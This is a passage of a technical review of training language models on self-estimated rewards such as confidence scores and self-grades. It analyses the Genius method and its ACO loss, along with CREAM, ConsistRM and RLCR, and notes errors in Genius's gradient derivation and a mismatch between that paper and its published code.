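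Here $k$ counts updates, $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is the advantage. The result holds for an idealised policy with a separate parameter for each response, trained with a variant of the policy gradient. If the reward is the mean log-probability and all responses have the same length, the advantage increases with $\log \pi_k$. The covariance is then positive and the entropy falls, unless all responses are equally probable. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about self-certainty and token entropy. Training on any of these three rewards makes the policy more certain, including on prompts where it is wrong.

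How well confidence tracks accuracy depends on which tokens the score covers. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the correlation was strongest over the last few tokens of a response and hardly present over the early ones. But confidence over the final tokens also tends to be too high. Once the reasoning has reached 631, the model is almost certain to copy 631 into the answer, whether or not the arithmetic was right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. A model they had trained with an answer key was right 63% of the time, and the probability of its answer tokens differed from its accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 37 if it had claimed complete certainty every time.

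GRPO also distorts confidence rewards by magnifying small differences between them. When all eight rollouts end in 621, a majority vote gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Confidence scores, however, almost never tie. If four rollouts have a mean log-probability of −0.30 and four have −0.31, dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The update then favours one wording of a correct solution over another as strongly as it would favour right answers over wrong ones.

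### Short answers and repeated text

He and colleagues compared the four confidence scores and the majority vote by training one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on a set of mathematics problems with each reward in turn. They tuned the settings separately for each reward and tested the resulting models on three sets of competition problems. The runs went wrong in different ways.

With whole-sequence probability as the reward, responses became too short. Every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so a longer derivation gets a lower reward even if each step is sound. Token entropy and mean log-probability led to repetition instead, because both are averages that a model can improve by adding predictable text. Suppose the model follows the three tokens of its wrong answer, 631, with 30 tokens of repeated text, each with probability 0.99. The whole-sequence probability falls from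 0.36 to 0.27, but the mean log-probability improves from −0.34 to −0.04.

He and colleagues suggest that normalising for length, for example by averaging the log-probabilities, would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But the mean log-probability already makes this correction, and in their own results it was one of the two scores that produced repetition.

Self-certainty and the vote degraded more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. He and colleagues attribute this to self-certainty sharpening the distribution less aggressively than direct maximisation of probability, and to the vote acting on answers rather than individual tokens. This is plausible, but self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so padding affects it in the same way.

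The ranking of the confidence scores differs between models. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, training collapsed within 20 steps with mean log-probability and within 40 with token entropy, but lasted all 80 steps with self-certainty. On Qwen3-4B, no run collapsed, and self-certainty did worst. After 80 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had gone from 59.1% to 78.8% with token entropy, 57.9% with mean log-probability and 52.2% with self-certainty.

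### Better reasoning or better formatting?

Intuitor's original results were strong, especially outside mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and also tested it on programming. On LiveCodeBench, which requires writing working code, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% after training with self-certainty but fell to 8.5% after training with an answer key. On CRUXEval-O, which requires predicting a program's output, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 41.6% with self-certainty and to 34.1% with the key. On the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, accuracy was higher with the key, at 82.6% compared with 79.2% for self-certainty.

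The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved far more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues note that the untrained model tended to produce repetitive text, so its starting score hardly measures its arithmetic, and much of the improvement probably came from learning to write a readable solution.

To look for this effect, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same kind of problems. They counted right answers separately from properly formatted ones in its responses to nearly all of MATH-500.

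| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

A grader that requires the right format would report a clear improvement over the first 20 steps, although the model solved no more problems than before. By step 40 it solved fewer. (The paper gives 235 right answers at that point, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

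Zhang and colleagues attribute both the gain and the loss to falling entropy. In one example, a model had to find the remainder of a polynomial division. Before training, it reached the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it hit the length limit. After 40 steps of training, it gave the answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it added up the terms wrongly and gave −5x + 3 without checking. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became rarer during training. On this account, models that already answer concisely have little to gain. Consistent with this, the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a version further trained to follow instructions, fell from 63.6% to 49.6% in 80 steps of training on self-certainty.

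Prabhudesai and colleagues improved six instruction-tuned models with RENT, which is evidence on the other side. They also trained each model with a reward for correct formatting alone. Formatting can't explain gains as large as those RENT produced for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.2% to 77.4% with the format reward and to 82.3% with RENT. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it rose from 11.0% to 15.6% with the format reward and to 27.0% with RENT.

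But on every benchmark except GSM8K, these models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models, and by a wide margin only for Mistral-7B (49.2% against 39.3%). Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards. Its average over the five benchmarks was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with random rewards, 55.9% with a majority vote and 57.7% with RENT. Without AIME, the majority vote and RENT score the same. The confidence reward therefore helps more than random rewards do, but random rewards produced about a third of its gain, and the evidence that the gain carries over to new questions is weak.

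### Grades that change

Self-grading replaces the model's token probabilities with its judgement. The grade that the model writes is itself a sample from the policy, so grading the same response again can give a different number. If the grades for a response vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ around an average that is off by $b$, then the mean of $k$ independent grades has an expected squared error of

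$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Taking three grades, as Yuan and colleagues did, cuts the second term to a third and leaves the first unchanged. Self-grading thus has the same two kinds of error as a vote, and more samples reduce only one of them.

Models' judgements vary considerably when repeated. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several models repeat their judgements on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), scores changed with the random seed and clustered near the top of the scale. In preference pairs, the chosen responses often scored above 8 out of 10, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. When the true gap is that small, a little variation can reverse the preference.

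Averages over many responses are much steadier than individual grades. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 responses per task ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is less reassuring for training, which uses each response's individual grade.

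Comparing two responses directly avoids the crowded scale, but the order of the responses can change the verdict. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one is known to be better. The model picked the better response in 78.6% of pairs, but picked it in both orders in only 69.7%. About one correct verdict in nine therefore depended on which response came first. Comparisons can also contradict one another, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models had inconsistent preferences in roughly a quarter of difficult cases.

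A model may also favour text that resembles its own. When it grades responses from different models, this bias gives an advantage to the model whose text is most like the grader's. In self-training, every candidate comes from the same policy, so a uniform bonus for familiar text would cancel out. The remaining bias favours the policy's most typical responses over its unusual ones, which is close to what a confidence score rewards.

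A model may give the same grade every time and still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) separately measures how often a model repeats its score and how well its scores match those of human raters.

### CREAM: comparing successive versions

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) repeats the grading with the previous version of the model, which is available because self-rewarding training produces a new version in each round. If two responses are about equally good, the two versions will often rank them differently. A loss that treats either ranking as certain then teaches the model a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

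Their graders do not write out scores, because models of around seven billion parameters do this poorly. The reward is DPO's implicit reward, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the version in round $t$ and $\pi_0$ is the initial model. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The current version writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The current and the previous version each rank the five by implicit reward.
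3. For each prompt, the trainer computes Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs that both versions put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total of ten.
4. The consistency rate $C$ is the average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts, or simply the share of pairs on which the versions agree.
5. The current version's best and worst responses become $y_w$ and $y_l$, and the model trains on

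$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w).$$

If the versions agree on eight of the ten pairs, $\tau = 0.6$ and $C = 0.8$. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. The softened loss is lowest when the model gives $y_w$ an 80% chance of being the better response, and rises beyond that point. At $C = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the model gives each response a 50% chance.

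The disagreement turned out to be large. For Llama 3 with ordinary self-rewarding, successive versions agreed on only 39% of pairs in one round and 46% in the next, both below the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. They chose the same best and worst responses for 3% and 12% of prompts, where chance would give 5%. With CREAM, agreement reached 92% in the second comparison. (For the first, the paper reports 73% in one place and 39% in another.)

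CREAM also improved accuracy. Averaged over five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, Llama 3 started at 80.2% after its initial fine-tuning. Ordinary self-rewarding took it to 80.7% after two rounds and down to 68.6% after five, while CREAM reached 83.4% and then held at 82.7%. The weaker Llama 2 started at 49.4% and reached 50.5% after two rounds of CREAM, compared with 59.4% when an external reward model supplied the rankings. For Llama 2, softening the labels prevented most of the damage from self-rewarding but raised accuracy much less than using a better grader.

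The method is also less selective than its motivation suggests. $C$ is an average over all prompts, so a pair on which the two versions agree completely gets the same softening as one on which they disagree. If $C$ falls below 0.5, as the reported 39% would imply, the loss favours the response that the current version ranked last. Wang, He and colleagues regard such a value as acceptable because it does not rely heavily on the reversed preference. They also tried fixed values of $C$, which gave 81.3% after two rounds on Llama 3. The computed value did two points better, but it is hard to say why, since it too is a single number in each round.

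### ConsistRM: remembering earlier verdicts

Liang and colleagues apply a similar idea to training the grader itself. Their model reads a question and two answers, writes a critique of each and gives a verdict of +1 or −1 for the answer it prefers. With eight rollouts per pair, let $s_{\text{now}}$ be the average verdict and $s_{\text{past}}$ the average of the pseudo-labels that the same pair received in earlier passes through the data. The new pseudo-label is

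$$\hat y = \mathrm{sign}\big(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{past}}\big).$$

For example, if five current verdicts are +1 and three are −1, then $s_{\text{now}} = 0.25$. If three of the four earlier labels were −1, then $s_{\text{past}} = -0.5$, and the new label is −1 even though most current verdicts are +1. If the two terms cancel, the pair gets no reward. Otherwise, a verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Matching verdicts whose critiques are most similar to the others get an extra 0.1.

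On five benchmarks of preference judgements, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9% before training. Training raised this to 71.7% with a plain majority vote, 72.5% with human labels and 73.5% with ConsistRM. Removing the memory of earlier labels lowered the score by 3.2 points, more than removing any other component. In this case, the pseudo-labels improved as the policy changed, with their accuracy rising from 80.3% to 91.5% over 320 steps.

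Liang and colleagues still needed human labels, because before training they discarded every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. Training also reduced the effect of the order of the responses but did not eliminate it. The trained Qwen3-4B was right on 80.3% of RewardBench pairs, but on only 74.2% when it had to be right in both orders.

Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the bonus for similar critiques with one for token-level confidence. On the two benchmarks they used for this comparison, the average score fell from 68.2% to about 65.4%, below the 66.7% the model reached with no bonus. They attribute the drop to the model becoming confident in wrong tokens.

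### What calibration would require

A confidence score would be a much safer reward if it were calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time. Damani and colleagues train for this directly with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = c - (q - c)^2.$$

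The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to state is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score lacks this second property, because an answer with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while one that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns 0.

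Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. When they trained it on correctness alone, the model was 63.0% accurate, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and the gap was 3 points.

Self-estimated rewards lack the answer key needed to determine $c$. Suppose a trainer instead sets $c$ to 1 whenever the answer matches the majority vote. The same derivation applies, but $p$ is now the probability of agreeing with the majority. A model that answers 631 nine times out of ten would learn to state 90% confidence in 631. That confidence would match how often the model gives the answer, but the training would add no information about the correct sum.

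A trainer could instead teach a model calibration on questions with known answers and rely on it for questions without them. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA model on six other sets of questions. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 21 points, compared with 46 for a model trained on correctness alone and 40 for the original model. Some of the calibration carries over, but stated confidence that is off by an average of 21 points is still a noisy reward.

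## How does Genius value a reasoning step, and how does its loss allow for error?

Genius uses a confidence score as its reward, and its training loss is designed to limit the harm from errors in that score. Xu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They trained it on 25,000 questions without answers from the Magpie collection and, in a separate run, on 32,000 from OpenHermes-2.5. Both collections consist of general requests that bear little resemblance to the test questions, so practice on the benchmarks is unlikely to explain the gains.

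### From eight candidate steps to one preference pair

The method builds a response one step at a time and keeps $M = 2$ partial solutions, or paths, as it goes. Each step works as follows:

1. The model writes $N = 4$ candidate next steps for each path, which makes eight candidates.
2. From each candidate, the model writes one simulated continuation to the end of the response, whose mean log-probability is the candidate's foresight score $f_i$.
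3. A softmax turns the eight scores into probabilities, $F(i) = e^{f_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{f_j/\tau}$. The lower the temperature $\tau$, the more the high scores dominate.
4. The trainer draws two candidates from $F$ to extend the paths. The foresight score of each becomes its value, $Q$, for use at the next step.
5. The response with the highest score becomes the preferred response $y_w$. The trainer draws the rejected response $y_l$ from the other seven, again in proportion to $F$.

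Both responses in a pair are complete, since each consists of a path, a candidate step and its continuation. Genius builds one pair at each of four steps per question, for a total of 100,000 pairs from Magpie and 128,000 from OpenHermes. This requires 32 simulated continuations per question.

Suppose one path for 563 + 247 − 189 has added the first two numbers to get 810, while the other has set out to subtract 189 from 563 first. Their values from the previous step are −0.25 and −0.60. The table gives invented scores for the eight candidates and their softmax probabilities at $\tau = 0.6$.

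| Path | Previous value | Foresight score | Probability under $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 first | −0.25 | −0.20 | 17.0% |
| 810 first | −0.25 | −0.28 | 14.9% |
| 810 first | −0.25 | −0.35 | 13.3% |
| 810 first | −0.25 | −0.40 | 12.2% |
| 563 − 189 first | −0.60 | −0.30 | 14.4% |
| 563 − 189 first | −0.60 | −0.45 | 11.2% |
| 563 − 189 first | −0.60 | −0.55 | 9.5% |
| 563 − 189 first | −0.60 | −0.70 | 7.4% |

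Suppose the top candidate subtracts 189 from 810 but makes a borrowing error and gets 631, which its continuation repeats as the answer. The candidate with a score of −0.30 correctly finds 563 − 189 = 374, and its continuation adds 247 to reach 621. The response ending in 631 has the highest score, so it becomes the preferred response. There is a 17% chance that the response ending in 621 becomes the rejected one, in which case the wrong answer is preferred to the correct one.

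In the example, the softmax favours the top candidates only mildly. Eight equal scores would give each candidate 12.5%, and the actual probabilities are not far from that because per-token averages tend to be similar. Xu and colleagues don't state their value of $\tau$, and a much smaller one would favour the top candidates more strongly.

### What the foresight score gets wrong

Confidence is a poor guide to value in this example because the score covers only the continuation, not the tokens of the candidate step itself. If the model gave the wrong digit in 631 a probability of only 0.5, the score leaves out that uncertainty but includes the model's high confidence when it copies 631 into the answer. A step that leaves more work to do gets a lower score, even if it is correct.

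A few weeks earlier, the same research group had described this danger in *φ-Decoding* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which uses simulated continuations to choose steps while a model answers a question, without any training. They warn that a model can become trapped in an incorrect step with "exceptionally high confidence". To prevent this, they group the continuations into clusters and favour candidates whose continuations resemble many of the others. Removing the clusters lowered average accuracy by between 0.95 and 1.97 points. Genius leaves them out and uses the score alone. However, clustering is a kind of vote, so it would not help where most continuations share the same mistake.

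The score also depends on chance, because each candidate step gets only one continuation. A sound step may score low because the model happened to sample an unlikely word later. As with repeated grades, averaging over more continuations would reduce this error but not the tendency to reward confident mistakes.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate amplifies the effect of chance. If all eight candidates were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the highest score would still be, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The procedure would label that response as preferred, and DPO would train on a difference in quality that doesn't exist. The procedure also labels a response as preferred when all eight are wrong, because every step yields a pair regardless of quality. Xu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that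 they changed the loss because a distribution calculated from a few rollouts may give a biased estimate of the step values.

### The advantage of a step

A candidate can score well because it is a good step or because it extends a good path. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues subtract the value of the previous step on the same path:

$$A_w = f_w - Q_w, \qquad A_l = f_l - Q_l.$$

The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and the rejected response, and each $Q$ is the previous value on that response's path. In the example, the preferred response has an advantage of −0.20 − (−0.25) = 0.05, and the rejected one has −0.30 − (−0.60) = 0.30. The rejected response has the lower score but the larger advantage, because the previous value on its path was lower.

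Rearranging the definitions shows when this can happen:

$$A_l - A_w = (Q_w - Q_l) - (f_w - f_l).$$

The second bracket is never negative, because the preferred response has the highest score. The rejected response therefore has the larger advantage only if its path was behind the preferred response's path by more than the current gap between their scores. If both responses extend the same path, the first bracket is zero and the rejected response can't have the larger advantage. The same is true of all first-step pairs, which start from the bare question and make up a quarter of the training data. At later steps, three of the seven candidates for rejection are on the same path as the preferred response. ACO can therefore affect only a minority of pairs unless the draws strongly favour the other path.

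In the example, only two of the seven possible rejected responses have a larger advantage than the preferred one. Together they have a 31% chance of being drawn.

In *φ-Decoding*, Xu and colleagues use the advantage, together with the clusters, to choose the steps. The candidate that leads to 621 would have ranked first among the eight by advantage alone. Genius ranks by the raw score and uses the advantage only afterwards, to decide how strongly to train against the rejected response.

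The advantage also has errors. In reinforcement learning, it is normally the value after a step minus the value expected before it. If value were the probability of eventually reaching the right answer, steps drawn from the policy would have an average advantage of zero, because the probability before a step is the average of the probabilities after it. This property makes the probability a martingale.

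Foresight scores lack this property. Suppose the rest of a solution has two halves of equal length, with mean log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.1. The value is −0.3 before the first half and −0.1 after it, so a step that merely writes out the first half as simulated has an advantage of +0.2. The value rises because the average no longer includes the difficult tokens. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) accordingly classes the step values in *φ-Decoding*, which also use changes in the foresight score, as heuristics.

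Sampling error is larger in the advantages as well. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about $1.4s$. For responses on different paths, the difference between two advantages involves four scores, so its error has a standard deviation of $2s$. ACO therefore corrects a noisy ordering with an even noisier comparison. If one unlucky continuation lowered a path's score at the previous step, the path will tend to show a large advantage at the next step because the next continuation is unlikely to be as unlucky.

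### The ACO loss

ACO, short for advantage-calibrated optimization, keeps DPO's log-ratios $u(y)$ but multiplies the one for the rejected response by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, u(y_w) - \beta\, w\, u(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad w = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{-(A_l - A_w)/\alpha}\right).$$

The weight $w$, which is unrelated to the subscript, equals 1 whenever the preferred response has at least as large an advantage as the rejected one, and the loss is then ordinary DPO. If the rejected response has the larger advantage, $w$ falls below 1 at a rate set by $\alpha$. The scores are fixed before training, so each pair keeps the same weight throughout.

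For the example pair, $A_l - A_w = 0.25$, so at $\alpha = 1$, the value Xu and colleagues used, the weight is $w = e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$. At $\alpha = 4$ it would be 0.94, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, ACO becomes DPO. At $\alpha = 1$, a gap of 0.69 halves the weight, and this gap corresponds to a factor of two in the typical probability of a token. Gaps that large are probably uncommon, although the paper doesn't show how the weights were distributed.

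The weight $w$ gives only limited protection. At the start of training, DPO would push the response ending in 631 up and the one ending in 621 down with equal force. ACO reduces the push against 621 by 22% but still promotes 631, the wrong solution, with full force. No value of $w$ reverses the preference. ACO's loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, however doubtful the pair, whereas the loss with CREAM's softened labels has a minimum at a finite gap.

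### Checking the gradient

Let $z = \beta\, u(y_w) - \beta\, w\, u(y_l)$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$. Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACO}} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right].$$

The factor $1 - \sigma(z)$ scales both gradients, and $w$ also scales the gradient of the rejected response. Xu and colleagues derive the same expression, but their next equation incorrectly sets $1 - \sigma(z)$ equal to $-z$ instead of $\sigma(-z)$. The missing sigmoid matters because $-z$ can take any value, while $1 - \sigma(z)$ always lies between 0 and 1.

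Genius concludes from the faulty equation that the scale drops when $w$ drops, so doubtful pairs are optimised less overall. This is true only if $u(y_l)$ is positive, which means that training has made the rejected response more probable than it was under the reference model. Lowering $w$ then raises $z$ and reduces the scale. If training has made the rejected response less probable, which is the purpose of the loss, $u(y_l)$ is negative, and lowering $w$ reduces $z$ and raises the scale.

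The table shows the force on each response, leaving out the common factor $\beta$, when $\beta = 0.1$, $w = 0.78$, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2.

| Change in log-probability of rejected response | DPO, either response | ACO, preferred response | ACO, rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.396 |
| −3 | 0.378 | 0.393 | 0.306 |
| −30 | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.057 |

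In the second row, ACO pushes the preferred response up slightly harder than DPO would, contrary to the claim. In the third row, it also pushes the rejected response down harder. A smaller $w$ gives less weight to each unit of decline in $u(y_l)$, so $u(y_l)$ must fall further to bring the loss down to the same level. A drop of 30 in log-probability is easy to reach in a response of several hundred tokens, so this case may well arise late in training.

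The force on the rejected response is always $w$ times the force on the preferred one, but this relative reduction is the only one that holds in every case. ACO therefore shifts the balance between the two responses but does not reliably give doubtful pairs less influence. Xu and colleagues left both the equation and the claim unchanged in the version published in July 2025 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

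A more serious problem is that the loss function in the published code, which Xu and colleagues present as their core implementation, sets the weight to the larger of 1 and the exponential, whereas the paper uses the smaller.

| $A_l - A_w$ | Weight in the paper | Weight in the code |
|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.10 | 1 | 1.11 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 1.28 |

The code never relaxes the penalty on a rejected response. It treats the example pair exactly as DPO would, and it increases the penalty on pairs where the score and the advantage agree. This could be a sensible loss, since it gives more weight to the rejected response in pairs that look reliable, but it isn't the loss the paper describes. The listing may contain a mistake that was absent from the training code. If the training runs did use this function, the results below come from a loss that increases the penalty in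 clear cases instead of relaxing it in doubtful ones.

### Results on Llama and Qwen

Xu and colleagues tested the trained model on seven reasoning benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, GPQA, ReClor and LogiQA (logic), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions), and ARC-Challenge (school science). Average accuracy rose from 49.65% to 57.08% after training on Magpie and to 56.90% after OpenHermes. With training on Magpie, self-rewarding with written grades reached 54.42%, and a method that builds its pairs by majority vote reached 52.12%. SPIN, which needs a reference response to each question, reached 55.59%.

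The Genius paper then kept the foresight pairs and changed only the loss. ROPO is a loss designed to tolerate wrongly ordered pairs, and IPO and SimPO are other variants of DPO.

| Loss | Average, Magpie | Average, OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.65% | 49.65% |
| ACO | 57.08% | 56.90% |
| DPO | 55.51% | 55.73% |
| ROPO | 55.30% | 55.25% |
| IPO | 52.31% | 52.20% |
| SimPO | 50.42% | 50.87% |
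| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.63% | 49.70% |

Plain DPO, without ACO, produced 5.86 of the 7.43 points gained on Magpie and 6.08 of the 7.25 gained on OpenHermes, roughly four-fifths of the improvement. The remaining 1.57 and 1.17 points are large enough to matter but hard to distinguish from chance. With test sets of this size, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points if the models' errors are independent. Variation between training runs would add to that, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Still, a small real effect is more likely than not, because training with ACO scored higher on both collections.

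Changing how pairs were collected had a larger effect. When candidate steps were scored only by the model's probability for the step itself, without simulated continuations, the average fell by 3.17 points on Magpie and 3.25 on OpenHermes. In another variant, which always kept the two highest-scoring candidates and rejected the lowest, the average fell by 4.10 and 3.10 points. The three effects are not strictly additive, since on Magpie they sum to more than the whole gain.

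Fine-tuning directly on the data, without comparing two responses, made the model worse on Magpie and hardly changed it on OpenHermes. The high-scoring responses are evidently not much better to imitate than what the model already writes, and the improvement comes from contrasting them with rejected responses.

Gains varied widely by benchmark. After training on Magpie questions, accuracy rose from 70.28% to 78.32% on GSM8K, from 30.52% to 34.64% on MATH, and from 58.91% to 72.53% on StrategyQA, which alone accounts for about a quarter of the average gain. Some of the StrategyQA gain may reflect formatting. A model trained with STaR on OpenHermes questions scored 19.34% on StrategyQA, far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. The grader must have been unable to parse many of its answers, and the untrained model may have lost points in the same way.

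Outside reasoning, the model's scores changed little. With Magpie, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 71.14% to 71.86%, and its score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, went from 69.65% to 71.60%. The exception is Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Both trained models scored exactly 50.00 there, up from 30.31. Two separately trained models are unlikely to both tie with the baseline to two decimal places, so this figure probably comes from a fault in the evaluation.

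The gains were smaller on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, at 3.52 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.16 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. Genius still improved both more than any competing method did. Xu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba's post-training had left less room for improvement. This would fit the pattern for confidence rewards, where models that already answer concisely gain little.

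*φ-Decoding* uses simulated continuations to choose reasoning steps when the model is answering. With this method, the untrained Llama model scored 86.58% on GSM8K, 64.00% on ReClor, 48.39% on LogiQA and 34.60% on GPQA. Training on Magpie with Genius produced between 47% and 64% of the gains from φ-Decoding. The trained model answers in one ordinary pass, whereas Xu and colleagues report that φ-Decoding uses about 48 times as much computation.

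### Is noise the reason ACO helps?

Xu and colleagues attribute ACO's advantage over DPO to noise in the pairs, but they did not measure how often the preferred response was the worse one. On mathematics problems with known answers, they could have counted the pairs in which the preferred response was wrong and the rejected one right, then checked whether $w$ was lower for those pairs than for the others. Without such a measurement, the accuracy figures are consistent with several explanations.

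Two results in Genius are mild evidence against the explanation from noise. First, ROPO did no better than DPO on either collection. If wrongly ordered pairs had lowered DPO's accuracy, a loss built to withstand them should have recovered some of it, unless its settings suited this data badly. Second, the variant that always rejected the lowest-scoring candidate trained a worse model, even though its pairs have the widest gaps in score and chance should reverse them least often. That variant also changed which paths survived, so the evidence is only suggestive. A response with a very low score may be so obviously bad that the model learns little from rejecting it.

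Another possibility is that ACO helps by changing how strongly training penalizes rejected responses, regardless of which pairs are wrong. Replacing every weight with the average of $w$ would test this, as would shuffling the weights randomly among the pairs. If either did as well as ACO, the advantages would not be identifying bad pairs. Xu and colleagues report neither test, and the discrepancy between the paper and the code makes both more useful.

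Genius's overall gain may come at least partly from fewer sampling errors rather than an ability to solve new problems. Xu and colleagues sampled the test answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, so an occasional unlikely token can spoil a solution. Training that concentrates probability on the model's usual choices makes these errors rarer, which raises measured accuracy even if the model can solve no new problems. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes these errors without training.

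Ye, Liang and Shan (2025) make such a comparison in *Thinking on the Fly*. They used Genius as a baseline for their own method, with the same Llama model and greedy decoding.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy decoding | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.88% | 48.60% | 6.67% |
| After Genius | 78.09% | 47.60% | 3.33% |

Xu and colleagues reported a gain of 8 points on GSM8K, but Ye and colleagues found a gain of 1.2. Genius scores almost the same in both papers, so nearly all of the difference comes from the untrained model, which scores 6.6 points higher under the conditions that Ye and colleagues used. In the same tests, the trained model solved five fewer problems than the untrained model on MATH-500. On AIME it solved one problem and the untrained model solved two, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported an improvement of two problems.

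This suggests that in mathematics, Genius mostly made the model's sampled answers more like its most probable ones. The comparison isn't exact, because Xu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompts for GSM8K and MATH, while Ye and colleagues gave the untrained model none. The sampling temperature of the original baseline is also uncertain, because *φ-Decoding* lists the same scores as that baseline for the untrained model on GSM8K, GPQA, ReClor and LogiQA but states a temperature of 0.6. Ye and colleagues also did not test logic or general reasoning, where Genius gained most.

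Small changes to the prompt also changed the untrained model's score by more than Genius did in this comparison. When Ye and colleagues appended a few untrained placeholder tokens to each question, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 80.67%.

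## How do other robust preference losses treat labels that may be wrong?

ACO reduces DPO's push against a rejected response when the step advantages contradict the label. Most other robust losses change how strongly the whole pair affects the update. To compare them, let

$$\nu = \sigma\big(\beta\, u(y_w) - \beta\, u(y_l)\big)$$

be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the labelled order. In this notation, the DPO gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived is, for one pair,

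$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1-\nu)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right].$$

The factor $1-\nu$ is the pair's weight, which is largest when the policy disagrees with the label.

Suppose a solution ending in 631 is wrongly labelled as better than one ending in 621. If the policy learns from other pairs to favour correct arithmetic, $\nu$ might fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the weight on the wrong label then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The label therefore pushes the policy towards the wrong answer more strongly as the policy improves. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this weighting risky for that reason.

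Random errors do less damage to DPO than this example suggests, at least with unlimited data. If the first response is truly preferred with probability $p$, and each label is reversed with probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$, Liang, Chen and colleagues prove that DPO learns a probability of $p + (1-2p)\varepsilon$. For $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ this is 0.74, so the preference is weaker but still favours the first response. But with limited data, a large model can also memorise individual wrong labels.

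### Assuming a flip rate: cDPO and rDPO

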